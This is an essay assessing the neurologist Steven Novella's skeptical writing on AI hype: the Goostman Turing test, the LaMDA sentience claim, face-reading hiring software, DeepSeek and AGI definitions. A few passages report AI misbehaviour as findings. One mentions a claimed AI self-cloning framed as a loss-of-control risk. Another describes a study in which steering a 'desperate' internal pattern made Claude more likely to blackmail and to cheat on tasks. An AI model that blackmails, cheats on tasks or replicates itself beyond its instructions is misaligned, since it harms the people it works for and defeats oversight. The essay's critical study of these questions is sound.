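# Steven Novella on AI hype and overstated claims about what AI can do

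## Who Novella is and how he weighs claims about AI

Steven Novella is an American neurologist and science communicator who has written about artificial intelligence since at least 2014. Science-Based Medicine's *Steven P. Novella, MD* describes him as an academic clinical neurologist at the Yale University School of Medicine, and Yale Medicine's *Steven Novella, MD* gives his rank as assistant professor. In 1996 he co-founded the group that became the New England Skeptical Society. In its early years he tested people who claimed paranormal powers, including a couple who could no longer work a Ouija board once they were properly blindfolded. He has hosted a weekly podcast, The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe, since 2005, and he and his co-hosts published a book of the same name in 2018. He also founded Science-Based Medicine, a website that examines medical claims, and is its executive editor.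 Most of his writing on AI is on his own NeuroLogica Blog, which *About The Author* (Novella, 2007) describes as covering neuroscience, general science, critical thinking and the media.

Novella does not build AI systems, and he writes about them as an informed outsider. NeuroLogica Blog's *AI and Scaffolding Networks* (2019) is a representative example. It discusses a commentary by Anthony Zador, who argued that genes wire animal brains to learn particular things quickly, and that AI developers could borrow the idea. Novella knows the neuroscience well. He explains how damage to the circuit that senses orientation to gravity causes a specific walking abnormality, and he calls Zador's points "old news" to neuroscientists. He does not know how far robot builders had already applied the idea, and he writes that he would like to hear from AI experts.

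Many of the claims he examines concern large language models (LLMs), which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) defines as the technology behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Developers train an LLM on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually train it further to answer questions and do tasks. LLMs can produce fluent but false statements, called hallucinations. Narrow AI is designed for one task or a limited set of tasks, such as playing chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of mental tasks, though researchers dispute the exact definition. Novella still classed LLMs as narrow AI in May 2025.

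### How he tests a claim

Novella describes a skeptic as someone who accepts a claim only to the degree that logic and a fair assessment of the evidence support it, and who applies this standard above all to their own claims. Readers have to piece together how this works in practice from posts written years apart, several of them about ESP and UFOs.

Novella starts by asking what the claim is. When someone suggested on X in December 2024 that OpenAI's o1 model amounted to AGI, he replied on NeuroLogica Blog (2024) that he was not sure what the person was claiming. He asked for an operational definition, one that specifies what people would have to observe for the term to apply. Without one, two people who disagree about whether a chatbot is "intelligent" have no way to find out who is right.

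Then he asks how plausible the claim is, meaning how likely it is given existing knowledge, before counting the new evidence. *The Role of Plausibility in Science* (NeuroLogica Blog, 2023) illustrates this with a driver whose dented fender has some blood and brown fur on it. Most people would accept the driver's story of hitting a deer, but the same evidence is nowhere near enough to support a story of hitting Bigfoot. A known mechanism also makes a claim more plausible, because a finding that nobody can explain fits badly with what scientists have already established.

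Novella favours a Bayesian treatment of this, and the rule is short:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To use invented numbers, if the ratio for the fender is 100, a deer story that starts at even odds ends at 100 to 1 in favour, while a Bigfoot story that starts at a million to 1 against ends at 10,000 to 1 against. On NeuroLogica Blog, Novella calls prior probability the heart of the difference between evidence-based medicine and "science-based medicine", a term he says he coined.

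The slogan for this approach is "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", which Novella credits to the astronomer Carl Sagan and defends at length in NeuroLogica Blog's *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence* (2007). By "extraordinary" he means contradicted by established scientific evidence, which is narrower than strange or unfamiliar. He also ranks evidence by quality. A drunkard's dim memory of a flying saucer and the wreckage of one are both evidence, but only the wreckage should count for much. Plausibility alone is not decisive, though. In medicine, he writes on Science-Based Medicine, it has to be weighed together with the clinical evidence.

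This step is somewhat weaker when he applies it to AI. ESP conflicts with laws of physics that have predicted reality very well for a long time. A claim that a chatbot can do a new mental task conflicts, at most, with a generalisation about earlier chatbots, and those generalisations go out of date quickly. A low prior in AI is therefore a much weaker reason for doubt than a low prior in physics, and a good test result should overturn it sooner. Novella also does not treat machine intelligence as implausible in principle. In the 2019 post, he expected the field to eventually reach human-level general AI.

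Novella explained the rest of his method most plainly to high school students who had asked him how to cope with AI-generated misinformation and deep fakes. He wrote up his answer in NeuroLogica Blog's *What To Do About AI Slop* (2025). He advised tracing any claim back to its original source and, if it matters, not accepting someone else's narrative about it. He also recommended using several sources with different perspectives, not letting other people curate what you see, and deliberately looking for information that contradicts the claim, "especially if it's something you want to be true".

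Novella also looks for rival explanations. His example is a team of physicists who reported neutrinos travelling faster than light. Other physicists were excited, but before believing the result they wanted every possible error examined and an independent replication. A fault in a cable had caused it. The same habit of listing the dull explanations before accepting the exciting one applies to AI, where they include a publicity motive, a flattering choice of test, or a person helping behind the scenes.

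He gave the students no trick for spotting AI output, because he thought any trick would soon be obsolete. Six-fingered hands were already disappearing from AI images, and the "blandly competent" prose was getting better. He concluded that a picture or video is no longer evidence of anything until someone verifies it independently. He also saw a drawback to that rule, because if every video is suspect, people can deny the real ones, at least for a news cycle.

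He also didn't think individual care was enough. He compared the problem to crime, where people can lock their doors but a society also needs police and street lighting. He supported watermarks or other tags on AI-generated content, bans on some kinds of it, and legal rights over the use of one's own image. He was sensible to concede that individual care has limits, since hardly anyone has time to trace more than a few claims a week to their origin. Even a reader who traces a claim about a new AI model may end up at a press release, because the original source is often the company that sells the model.

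### DeepSeek as a worked example

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a free chatbot of the same name on January 20, 2025, and American technology stocks fell sharply. Novella wrote about it on January 28 in *The Skinny on DeepSeek* (NeuroLogica Blog, 2025), when most readers had heard only that something big had happened. He separated what was new from what was not.

Novella judged DeepSeek's chatbot about on par with ChatGPT and saw no breakthrough in quality. The news was the reported cost. By his account, DeepSeek claimed to have trained the model for $8 million, against more than $100 million for GPT-4 (the post omits the word "million"), mainly using lower-power chips along with a stock of high-end chips that the US had banned from export to China. The industry had assumed that better models would need ever larger investments. If that was wrong, existing AI companies might be overvalued,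 which is how Novella explained a 3% fall in the Nasdaq.

Novella's sorting of the claims holds up well, but his details are weaker. DeepSeek put its training cost at $5.5 million, according to the London Review of Books, which compared that figure with OpenAI's operating expenses of around $9 billion for 2024. That comparison sets the cost of one model against a whole company's annual expenses, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *Debunking 10 Popular Myths About DeepSeek* lists a version of it as a myth. Novella at least compared one training cost with another. The same list includes the idea that the chipmaker Nvidia lost $600 billion in value because its stock was overpriced, which is close to the only explanation Novella gave for the fall in the market as a whole.

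Observers at the time disagreed a little about the quality of DeepSeek's R1 model. Science Friday's *How DeepSeek's AI Compares To Established Models* (2025) described it as performing as well as leading systems or better. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On DeepSeek’s r1*, judged it slightly worse than OpenAI's o1 but dramatically cheaper. "About on par" is a reasonable summary of these views. Mowshowitz also stressed that R1 was an open model. Novella left this out, although it bears directly on his worry that cheap AI would spread faster than anyone could manage the risks.

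Novella falls short of his own standard in one passage of the post. He reports that an AI had recently "demonstrated the ability to clone itself", and adds that people have often considered this a tipping point for losing control. He should have asked what the claim was, but he does not explain what counted as cloning or what tools and instructions the system had. Those details matter because a program that copies its files when a researcher has set it up to do so is very different from one that escapes.

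### Hype and substance at once

By the spring of 2025, Novella could almost guarantee that any interviewer would ask him whether AI would help or hurt, and whether it was real or a sham. He answers in *The AI Conundrum* (NeuroLogica Blog, 2025) that all of these are true at once.

He describes two stories that scientifically literate people tell about AI. In one, AI is mostly hype. LLMs are a big advance in handling language, but they are still narrow AI and hallucinate because they have no true understanding of concepts. Their output is flawed and brittle, tending to fail outside the conditions the system was trained for, and much of it feeds on other people's creative work. In the other story, AI has made incredible strides and its real potential is only now becoming clear. Novella thinks the same data can support either. Confirmation bias helps both persist, since anyone who has settled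 on one story can easily find examples that fit it. People also see different parts of the field, so someone who sees mainly novelty videos and someone who follows laboratory research will form honest but different impressions.

People were still telling both stories a year later. In *Rashomon-AI*, the economist Brad DeLong set a bullish 2026 essay by the technology analyst Ben Thompson next to an account by someone who kept trying and failing to think of a helpful use for AI.

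Novella supports "both" mainly by comparing AI to the early web. A colleague of his once predicted that the internet would be a fad with no real application, like CB radio. Meanwhile, investors were inflating a bubble that Novella calls "literally mostly hype". The bubble burst, but the web still changed how people shop, read news and communicate. He writes that AI is the same, "just at an earlier part of the curve".

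The analogy does show that a financial bubble and a useful technology can exist together, though people on both sides argue as if one ruled out the other. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of LLMs, forecast that the AI bubble would likely fall apart in 2026, but he expected LLMs to survive. He reasoned that systems without an internal model of the world cannot be reliable, and that unreliable systems earn limited profits. The bubble had not fallen apart by early December 2026. If it had, the web's history suggests that the crash would have been much better evidence about share prices than about what the models could do.

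The comparison with the web in 2000 can't show how much of AI is substance and how much is hype. Choosing the web is also a problem, for a reason Novella had explained eighteen years earlier in a 2007 post on NeuroLogica Blog. Winston Wu, a critic of skeptics, had compared ESP to electromagnetism before its discovery. Novella objected that Wu was looking back only at ideas that had stood the test of time and forgetting the many that had not. The web also lasted, but CB radio, which is in the same story, faded. Only evidence about AI, examined use by use, can settle which of the two it resembles.

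The "mostly hype" side has a better case than the one Novella gives it. Emily Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, host a podcast that debunks AI claims and wrote the book *The AI Con*. In *A Bad Case of Hype-itis*, an episode of their podcast, Hanna and Bender (2026) criticize an essay by Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco. Wachter had written that he now consults ChatGPT and a specialist tool called OpenEvidence the way he once consulted colleagues, and that AI only has to be better than the present system, not perfect.

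Hanna and Bender's reply is mostly about evidence and responsibility. Hanna argues that robust evaluations do not exist, because health developers rely on a very small set of benchmarks, typically written by the vendors themselves. Bender adds that even a good evaluation might not stay valid, because these are closed products and a company can change one after a hospital has approved it. Wachter reviews the answers carefully before acting, but a doctor who checks what the machine produced may still miss what it left out. The tools also change how people behave. Bender describes medical interpreters who no longer knew whether to translate when physicians began talking to the AI note-taker in the middle of a visit. Their most important objection is about accountability. A patient who gets bad advice from a doctor can identify who is responsible, but they see nobody who is responsible for a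 chatbot's advice.

Novella disagrees with this view because of AI's results. He holds that AI already equals or beats clinicians at several tasks and has sped up research in many fields, and that these uses "pretty much destroy" the idea that AI is all hype. Even a few sound examples would refute that idea, but he began the post with people who think AI is *mostly* hype, and a list of successes, however good, cannot refute a claim about proportions. He also grants that other proposed applications may well be mostly hype, with snake oil peddlers hoping to cash in. His evidence also falls short of his own standards. He describes no particular study in the post and refers instead to the dozens of science press releases he reads every week, which are far removed from the original source.

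Hanna and Bender overreach in the other direction. If nobody has evaluated medical chatbots properly, the right response is to withhold judgement, but the episode's blurb calls "Dr. ChatGPT" even worse than searching for symptoms on Google. Hanna doubts that anyone can fairly compare a doctor's consultation with a chatbot's answer. If she is right, that undercuts the claim that chatbots are "worse" as much as Wachter's claim that they are "better".

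Novella's argument from results does not answer their point about accountability, because a system could be very accurate and still leave an injured patient with nobody to hold responsible. He is close to them on the remedy, though. He thinks society basically failed to regulate social media and will probably repeat the mistake with AI. His biggest worry is that authoritarian governments will use AI for surveillance and oppression, which they could do only if it works.

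## Claims he rejected: a Turing test pass, a sentient chatbot and hiring software

Novella believes AI is both hyped and real, so he has to judge each claim about it separately. Several claims he rejected between 2014 and 2022 are now old enough to check against later evidence.

### Eugene Goostman and the Turing test

On June 7, 2014, the University of Reading held a Turing test competition at the Royal Society in London. The test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, assesses whether a machine can pass for a person in text conversation. The organisers announced that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had become the first program to pass, which they called a "historic milestone" in their press release.

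Novella responded three days later in NeuroLogica Blog's *Turing Test 2014* (2014). By his account, thirty judges each had five-minute conversations with a person and a program, then decided which was which. A program passed if it fooled more than 30% of the judges. Goostman fooled 33%, or ten judges, the fewest needed to pass.

Novella thought the organisers had run the contest reasonably well, but he objected to the character Goostman played, a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. A judge could attribute an odd answer to the boy's age or his English, so the program could pass despite mistakes that would have exposed it if it had played an educated adult. This made the test easier to pass, and Novella called it "essentially gamed".

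He also argued that even a fair win would not have proved intelligence. The test measures how well a program simulates conversation, which he considered a useful part of AI. He compared such a program to a robot that looks and moves exactly like a person, which would be a convincing simulation but not artificial life.

Scott Aaronson pointed out in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News* that Turing predicted programs would fool people 30% of the time by 2000, but never made that figure a pass mark. Novella repeated the threshold without questioning it, although he advises others to trace claims to their source. The threshold is also strangely low if Novella described the test's format correctly. A judge who guesses at random which of two partners is human will choose the program half the time, which is more often than the judges chose Goostman.

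Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, also chatted with a version of Goostman online. He asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest is bigger, and the program replied that it couldn't make a choice right now. When he asked how many legs a camel has, it answered "something between 2 and 4", and it gave the same answer for an ant. Aaronson pointed out that at 13 he knew how many legs a camel has. So the program's 13-year-old persona is less of an excuse than Novella supposed, and the judges who were fooled probably asked easy questions or accepted evasions. Vladimir Veselov, one of Goostman's creators, agreed that the contest conditions had made things simpler and saw "no scientific breakthrough" in the result.

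Eleven years later, LLMs passed a much stricter version. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers and analysed 1,023 games. In each game an interrogator chatted with a person and a program side by side for five minutes, then judged which one was human. To pass, a program had to be judged human about half the time, so that interrogators could not reliably tell it from the person. The researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak program. They gave two of the LLMs detailed instructions for playing a character in some games and minimal instructions in others.

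| System | Chosen as the human, with persona | Chosen as the human, without persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| ELIZA | – | 23% |
| GPT-4o | – | 21% |

The persona looks a lot like Goostman's. The instructions described a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, mostly replies in fewer than five words and knows little about the world. Jones and Bergen considered whether the models had passed by using "cheap tricks" like these, but argued that tricks could not be enough because the program had to seem more human than the person in the other window.

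That answer is only partly convincing. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only about 12%. Many said they judged by how their partner wrote, so a program that imitated a teenager's typing well could fool them. The interrogators who did best said something bizarre or tried to override the program's instructions, but few interrogators did either.

Even so, Novella's complaint about gaming mostly doesn't apply to this experiment. There was no lenient pass mark, and the undergraduates chose GPT-4.5 over their fellow students 69% of the time. His objection that the test measures simulated conversation still holds, and Jones and Bergen agree with it, calling the test a measure of "humanlikeness" and saying it does not test intelligence directly. But if conversation cannot prove whether a program is intelligent, Novella could not conclude from Goostman's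 poor conversation that there was "no actual intelligence" behind it. He had to base that statement on what he knew about how chatbots worked.

### LaMDA

In June 2022, Google suspended engineer Blake Lemoine for breaking his confidentiality agreement. He had released the transcript of a conversation with LaMDA, a Google chatbot, which he believed had become sentient. Google denied that LaMDA was sentient, and most experts seemed to agree. Novella also agreed in NeuroLogica Blog's *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (2022), though he found the chatbot's output "damn impressive".

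Novella started with LaMDA's purpose, which was to simulate human conversation, including the appearance of feelings and understanding. Since Google built it to do this, people should expect a moving conversation about its feelings whether or not it has any. In the odds formula, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the transcript barely changes the odds. This is his best argument, and it removes Lemoine's evidence, but it does not show that LaMDA felt nothing. For that, Novella needed reasons to think sentience unlikely from the start.

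One reason he gave was that LaMDA only reacted. A human brain generates activity all the time, but LaMDA never interrupted the conversation with a thought of its own. This is weak evidence, because a program that can write only when someone sends it a message cannot interrupt, whatever is happening inside it. Novella more or less concedes the point later in the post, where he says developers could program a future LaMDA to fake all the signs he found missing, adding some spontaneity and quirkier emotions until nobody could tell the difference.

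He argued that LaMDA's emotions were suspiciously human, since there was no reason for feelings that emerged in a machine to be exactly like ours. He would have found the claim more persuasive if LaMDA had shown odd behaviours that made it worse at imitating people. He also saw "no mechanism" for LaMDA to have emotions, since nobody had programmed any and it lacked the functions from which they could emerge.

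Researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, have since looked for something like emotion inside a language model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories about it and subtracted the average for all the emotions, which left a distinctive pattern. These patterns also appeared in other text where one would expect them. When the researchers changed only the dose in a user's message about taking Tylenol for back pain, the emotion patterns changed too.

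The researchers then tested whether the patterns affected the model's behaviour. They had the model choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to give each activity a chess-style rating. When they added the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity, the activity's rating rose by 212 points on average. Adding the "hostile" pattern lowered it by 303. Adding "desperate" also made the model more likely to resort to blackmail and to cheat on tasks, according to a summary of the work by Will, Mitch and colleagues in the Digital Minds Newsletter.

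Sofroniew and colleagues call these "functional emotions" and stress that they do not imply that the model feels anything. They also found no persistent neural activity that holds an emotional state, although the model can track one by looking back over the conversation. Outside Anthropic, Stanford's Luo Lab, a neuroscience group, wrote in *How emotions affect LLMs* that it is debatable whether such computations can teach us anything about those in biological brains.

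Novella's "no mechanism" now looks too strong as a general statement about language models. Nobody deliberately gave Claude these patterns, but they influence its behaviour somewhat as emotions influence a person's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a much later model than LaMDA, so the study does not show what LaMDA contained. If Novella meant a mechanism for feeling something, the study provides no evidence of one, and his conclusion still holds.

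His argument about human-sounding emotions is weaker. The Anthropic researchers reason that a model learns to represent anger or desperation because this helps it predict what an angry customer or a desperate character will write next. Emotion-like states learned from human writing would naturally resemble human emotions. So although LaMDA's human-sounding emotions were a good reason to distrust the transcript, they were weak evidence that nothing emotion-like lay behind it.

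Novella returned to the case in NeuroLogica Blog's *Is AI Sentient* (2023), after Lemoine had defended himself in an interview. Lemoine did not think a non-sentient entity could have held such a conversation. When the host asked whether LaMDA could just be a really good chatbot, he replied that it could be a really good sentient chatbot. Novella thought this dodged the question of what testable difference there is between a sentient chatbot and a non-sentient one. But Novella's own answer begins by defining a chatbot as something that doesn't understand its words, which assumes part of what he wanted to show.

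His argument was stronger when he wrote that nobody can infer sentience from output without knowing something about the process that produced it. He admitted that even a test he had discussed twelve years earlier was out of date. Koch and Tononi had proposed showing a machine a photograph with something wrong in it, such as a computer with a plant in place of the keyboard. They assumed that nobody could program a machine for every such oddity. Novella conceded that this no longer held for models trained on most of the internet.

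The process is also hard to see. Novella acknowledged that engineers often cannot explain how a trained system arrived at a particular output. He expected this to get worse, and thought there would eventually be an AI about which people "truly will not know". Work like Anthropic's is at least an attempt to examine the process, so it is more useful on this question than another transcript.

Novella attributed Lemoine's belief to "hyperactive agency detection", the human tendency to see a purposeful mind where there isn't one. Developers had spent decades building software that acts as if it has a mind, so it was bound to fool someone eventually. He saw no reason why technical skill should protect an engineer from being fooled.

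This plausibly explains Lemoine's mistake, but people do not always credit machines with minds out of gullibility. Jones and Bergen found that many of the interrogators who took ELIZA for a human did so because it did not behave as they expected an AI to. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". Over-detection also explains only why someone might believe a claim on poor evidence, not whether the claim is false.

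The argument resumed in 2026. As Will and colleagues recount, the biologist Richard Dawkins spent three days talking to Claude and told it that it was conscious, whether it knew it or not. Gary Marcus replied that Dawkins had mistaken outputs for internal states. Anil Seth accused Dawkins of arguing from personal incredulity, a fallacy he had warned others against. Novella had raised essentially the same objections to Lemoine. Henry Shevlin, however, warned that being certain AI is *not* conscious is dogmatism rather than scientific consensus, and Novella's flat verdict that "LaMDA isn't it" is open to some of that criticism.

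### Software that reads personality from a face

By 2022, companies were selling employers software they claimed could judge job applicants' personalities from their faces. Novella calls himself a big fan of AI, but in *AI Snake oil* (NeuroLogica Blog, 2022) he warned that many people see it as a kind of magic and give it undeserved authority. A vendor can then sell them a worthless method by adding AI to it.

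He illustrated this with technical analysis, in which investors try to predict share prices from past price movements and ignore the underlying business. Novella considers it similar to astrology, though he admits to skipping some nuance. A fast, powerful AI could do technical analysis impressively, but its predictions would be no better founded. He said the same of software that judges applicants by their handwriting. Better AI can't fix it, because handwriting analysis is "inherently pseudoscience". He put personality profiles based on photographs in the same class. He allowed that better AI could correct other faults, such as bias, if developers specifically trained it to.

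The argument is valid, but it depends on a factual premise. No algorithm can find information about character in handwriting if there is none to find, but if a face contains a little, a better algorithm might find more of it than a worse one. Whether face-reading software is pseudoscience therefore depends partly on how much information about character the photographs contain.

Novella relied on Chris Vallance's BBC story, *AI tools fail to reduce recruitment bias*, about research at the University of Cambridge. In *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, Drage and Mackereth (2022) studied how vendors market the tools. They did not test the tools, although the BBC headline suggests that someone had. They searched the websites and white papers of HireVue, Retorio and myInterview for terms such as "bias" and "race", and analysed the claims they found. They argue that vendors are wrong to promise to strip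 race and gender out of hiring, because these are not separate attributes that a programmer can delete. They also argue that the software helps to create the "ideal candidate" it supposedly identifies.

Their paper does cite some tests by journalists. A Bavarian broadcaster found that a change of clothes could alter Retorio's assessment of an applicant's personality, and reporters at MIT Technology Review got different results when they took myInterview's test in different languages. The Cambridge researchers also worked with students to build a "Personality Machine", whose scores changed with the brightness or contrast of a photograph. The demonstration is effective, but one of the students calls the tool a "toy version" of the models they believed vendors were using, in the University of Cambridge's *Claims AI can boost workplace diversity are spurious and dangerous, researchers argue*.

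Novella told his readers that the data so far showed that AI locks in existing biases, but the Cambridge paper did not measure this. The closest example in the BBC story is a recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned because it discriminated against women, and it analyzed CVs, not faces. Novella would have noticed this if he had traced the story back to the paper.

A much larger study has since tested whether photographs predict anything about careers. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to score the LinkedIn photographs of 96,909 MBA graduates on the "Big Five" traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Kachur, Osin and colleagues (2020) had trained the algorithm for *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images*, using photographs of volunteers who also filled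 in a personality questionnaire.

The scores did predict careers to some extent. Men in the most "desirable" fifth of scores earned 8.4% more in their first job after the MBA than men in the least desirable fifth, and for women the gap was 11.8%. Controlling for school, race, age, attractiveness and features of the photograph such as blur and smiling shrank the gaps to 4.3% for men and 4.7% for women. People's scores were also much the same in their LinkedIn photographs as in student directory photographs from about eight years earlier, so this algorithm was probably responding to more than the lighting.

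That is awkward for Novella, because a method that carries no information should not predict anything. But if recruiters simply prefer certain faces, an algorithm could predict career success without detecting anything about character. Guenzel and colleagues list other people's reactions to a face as one possible link between faces and personality, alongside genes and hormones, and leave the mechanism to other researchers. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Your Face Predict Your Salary?* mentions that the graduates never took a personality test, so nobody could check whether the algorithm had scored them correctly. The pay figures were also estimates that a data company derived from job titles, employers, locations and seniority.

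In their updated version, *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) partly answer this by reporting that people earn more when their photo scores match the demands of their occupation. A general preference for good-looking people would not obviously produce that pattern, though recruiters' ideas of what a salesperson should look like might.

Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024) argue Novella's side more carefully in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*. They see such software as a revival of physiognomy, the old practice of judging character from appearance. They criticise Kachur's team for treating successful prediction as confirmation that faces and personalities share a biological cause. They also reject the idea that the algorithm is more objective than human judgement, because it learned from people's descriptions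 of themselves.

The size of the effect matters more to an employer than the label. In a validation sample, the algorithm's scores correlated with people's own questionnaire answers at 0.14 to 0.36. If both measures follow a bell curve, an employer who picks whichever of two applicants has the higher score for conscientiousness will choose the one who reports being more conscientious about 54% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

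"Inherently pseudoscience" is therefore too strong for faces, where there seems to be a weak signal of uncertain origin. Novella was still right to warn employers against the software, because a signal this weak cannot support a confident profile of an individual applicant. Guenzel and colleagues do not recommend it for hiring either. They ask whether it is ethical to reject people for facial features they can hardly change, which would be a problem even if the software worked well.

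### A homeopath and ChatGPT

Novella later described an "oracle problem" on Science-Based Medicine, in which people treat a chatbot as an unquestionable authority. Defenders of pseudoscience increasingly send him chatbot output as evidence. One of them, Dana Ullman, advocates homeopathy, which treats illness with extremely diluted substances. Ullman challenged Novella to debate ChatGPT on how homeopathic "nanodoses" could affect the body, and suggested he prepare by reading three conversations with it on Ullman's blog.

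Novella asked ChatGPT himself. According to its answer, no homeopathic remedy has convincing, reproducible evidence of working better than a placebo for any particular condition, and there is no convincing basic science for the high dilutions that classical homeopathy uses, typically those beyond about 12C. A 12C remedy has been diluted a hundredfold twelve times, a factor of 10²⁴. A mole of a substance contains about 6 × 10²³ molecules, so a remedy that began with a whole mole would contain less than one molecule of the original substance on average.

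Novella suspected sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users and praise their ideas. That is plausible, but he did not really test it. He reports one answer to each of two neutral questions, and he did not repeat them in Ullman's wording to see whether the answers changed. ChatGPT's agreement with Novella is also no better evidence than its agreement with Ullman. His case against homeopathy rests instead on the chemistry and the clinical trials.

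Ullman had also sent a quotation from a 2014 review of homeopathy trials, which noted that four of five earlier reviews had found a probable difference from placebo. Novella looked up the review's conclusion and found that Ullman had left out a sentence in which the reviewers urged caution because the evidence was of low or unclear quality.

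## The claim that general AI has arrived or is near

In December 2024, Vahid Kazemi of OpenAI wrote on X that, in Kazemi's opinion, AGI had already arrived and the company's new o1 model made this clearer. Kazemi meant a system "better than most humans at most tasks", not one that beats every human at everything. Kazemi also responded to the complaint that LLMs merely follow a recipe, arguing that nobody can really explain what such a large network learns, and that science is a recipe too: observe, hypothesize, verify. Scientists have better intuitions than other people, Kazemi added, but they built them through trial and error.

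Novella replied on December 9, 2024, in *Have We Achieved General AI* on NeuroLogica Blog. He noted that he had predicted a long controversy over whether AGI had arrived. People are still arguing about it two years later, though the prediction was fairly safe because the term had no agreed definition. He also set aside the possibility that Kazemi was promoting o1, which was fair because a motive for making a claim doesn't make it false.

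### What would count as AGI

Novella found that most definitions of AGI require both breadth and human-level ability, but differ on whether the system must also understand what it is doing, be self-aware or produce something original. Kazemi's wording avoids these additional requirements, and Novella granted that under it the claim was "somewhat reasonable". He wrote that people who make such claims should put them in the form "If you define X this way, then this is X."

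Novella conceded a little too much. Kazemi's definition is less measurable than it sounds, because it doesn't specify which tasks count or how to count them, and the result depends largely on those choices. Most people cannot balance a chemical equation or read a contract in Portuguese, so a system that is merely competent at thousands of specialised tasks already beats most humans at them. Looking after a toddler, which many people do well, might be a single item on the same list.

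Other definitions have the same problem to different degrees. Columbia Engineering's *What's AGI and Why Are AI Experts Skeptical* describes a test by Nils Nilsson, an early AI researcher: whether a program could work as an accountant, a construction worker or a marriage counselor. Ben Goertzel, who founded an AGI company, suggested a program that could get through college. An outsider could at least watch a machine attempt either test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described AGI as anything "generally smarter than humans", and it is hard to see what observation would show that a machine had met that definition.

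Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, recalls that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter once collected some 70 expert definitions of intelligence, no two of which quite agreed. Brock objects that people speak of intelligence in amounts without having shown that it comes in amounts. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI*, contrasts OpenAI's estimate that the world is 70% to 80% of the way to AGI with a cognitive scientist's view that it is nowhere close. OpenAI's estimate is open to Brock's objection, and such a percentage means little until people agree on what counts as AGI.

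### Learning from people

Novella's main argument against calling LLMs better than humans is that they work by using what humans have produced. His example is art. Artists have influences, but some create something truly new, drawing on emotion and on what it is like to be human. An AI has no experiences to draw on, so he thinks it can only learn the patterns in human art and generate imitations. He asks how it can be better than people at art when it depends on them completely, and he says everything else LLMs do depends on people in the same way.

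That conclusion doesn't follow, because Kazemi's definition is only about how good an ability is, not where it came from. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned from records of human games and then improved by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and those wins were real even though it had learned from human players.

Art is also an unusually favourable example for Novella. People may value a painting partly because somebody felt something and expressed it, and if so, a machine's lack of experience is a defect in its work. Nobody judges a proof or accounting software by whether its maker felt something.

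A related scholarly argument avoids this mistake. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* in 2025 that people should think of large models primarily as a cultural and social technology for using information other people have accumulated, rather than as intelligent agents. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Three-Toed Sloth, 2025), Shalizi puts LLMs in the same class as writing and printing, and describes them as a new form of information retrieval more than as minds. This view concerns what kind of thing a model is, and it could be right even if models outperform people.

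But if "retrieval" is meant at all literally, models should produce little that nobody already knew. According to a news article excerpted on Slashdot in 2025, people can come up with entirely new ideas, while machines "typically repeat or enhance what they have seen before". That expectation faced a hard test in mathematics in 2026.

### Understanding

Novella reports that many experts still regard LLMs as really good autocompletes, which simulate thought by simulating language, and he largely agrees. Kazemi argues that nobody knows what a huge network has learned. Novella replies that "we know what it is not doing", and that its output and programming show roughly how it works.

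Novella is too confident here. When he discussed the LaMDA chatbot, he accepted that engineers often cannot explain how a trained system reached its output. "Predicting the next word" describes the task developers train a model to do, but it doesn't describe what the model has to compute to do it well. Novella also never says what observation would show that a machine understands something, although he had just asked Kazemi for that kind of definition.

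Vafa, a researcher interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), has a more concrete test. A person who knows Manhattan has a single map of it in mind, whichever way they turn. Vafa's AI implied one map after a right turn and a completely different one after a left turn. He concluded that it had no conception of Manhattan and relied on countless memorised rules that usually work. The result supports Novella's position for the system Vafa examined. The test is useful because a later model could pass it.

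Other researchers read the evidence the opposite way. In a *New Yorker* article by James Somers, excerpted in UCLA Faculty Association's *Just a Thought* (2025), the neuroscientist Doris Tsao says that machine learning has taught us more about the essence of intelligence than neuroscience has in a hundred years. Her statement is weaker evidence than Vafa's maps because it is one expert's opinion of a whole field, but it shows that a person can understand how brains work without reaching Novella's conclusion.

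Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a fuller case in a *Nature* commentary in February 2026. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and argue that current AI has it. In passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they argue that people infer each other's understanding from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than LLMs now provide. They accept that no single test is decisive and that any exact threshold would be arbitrary.

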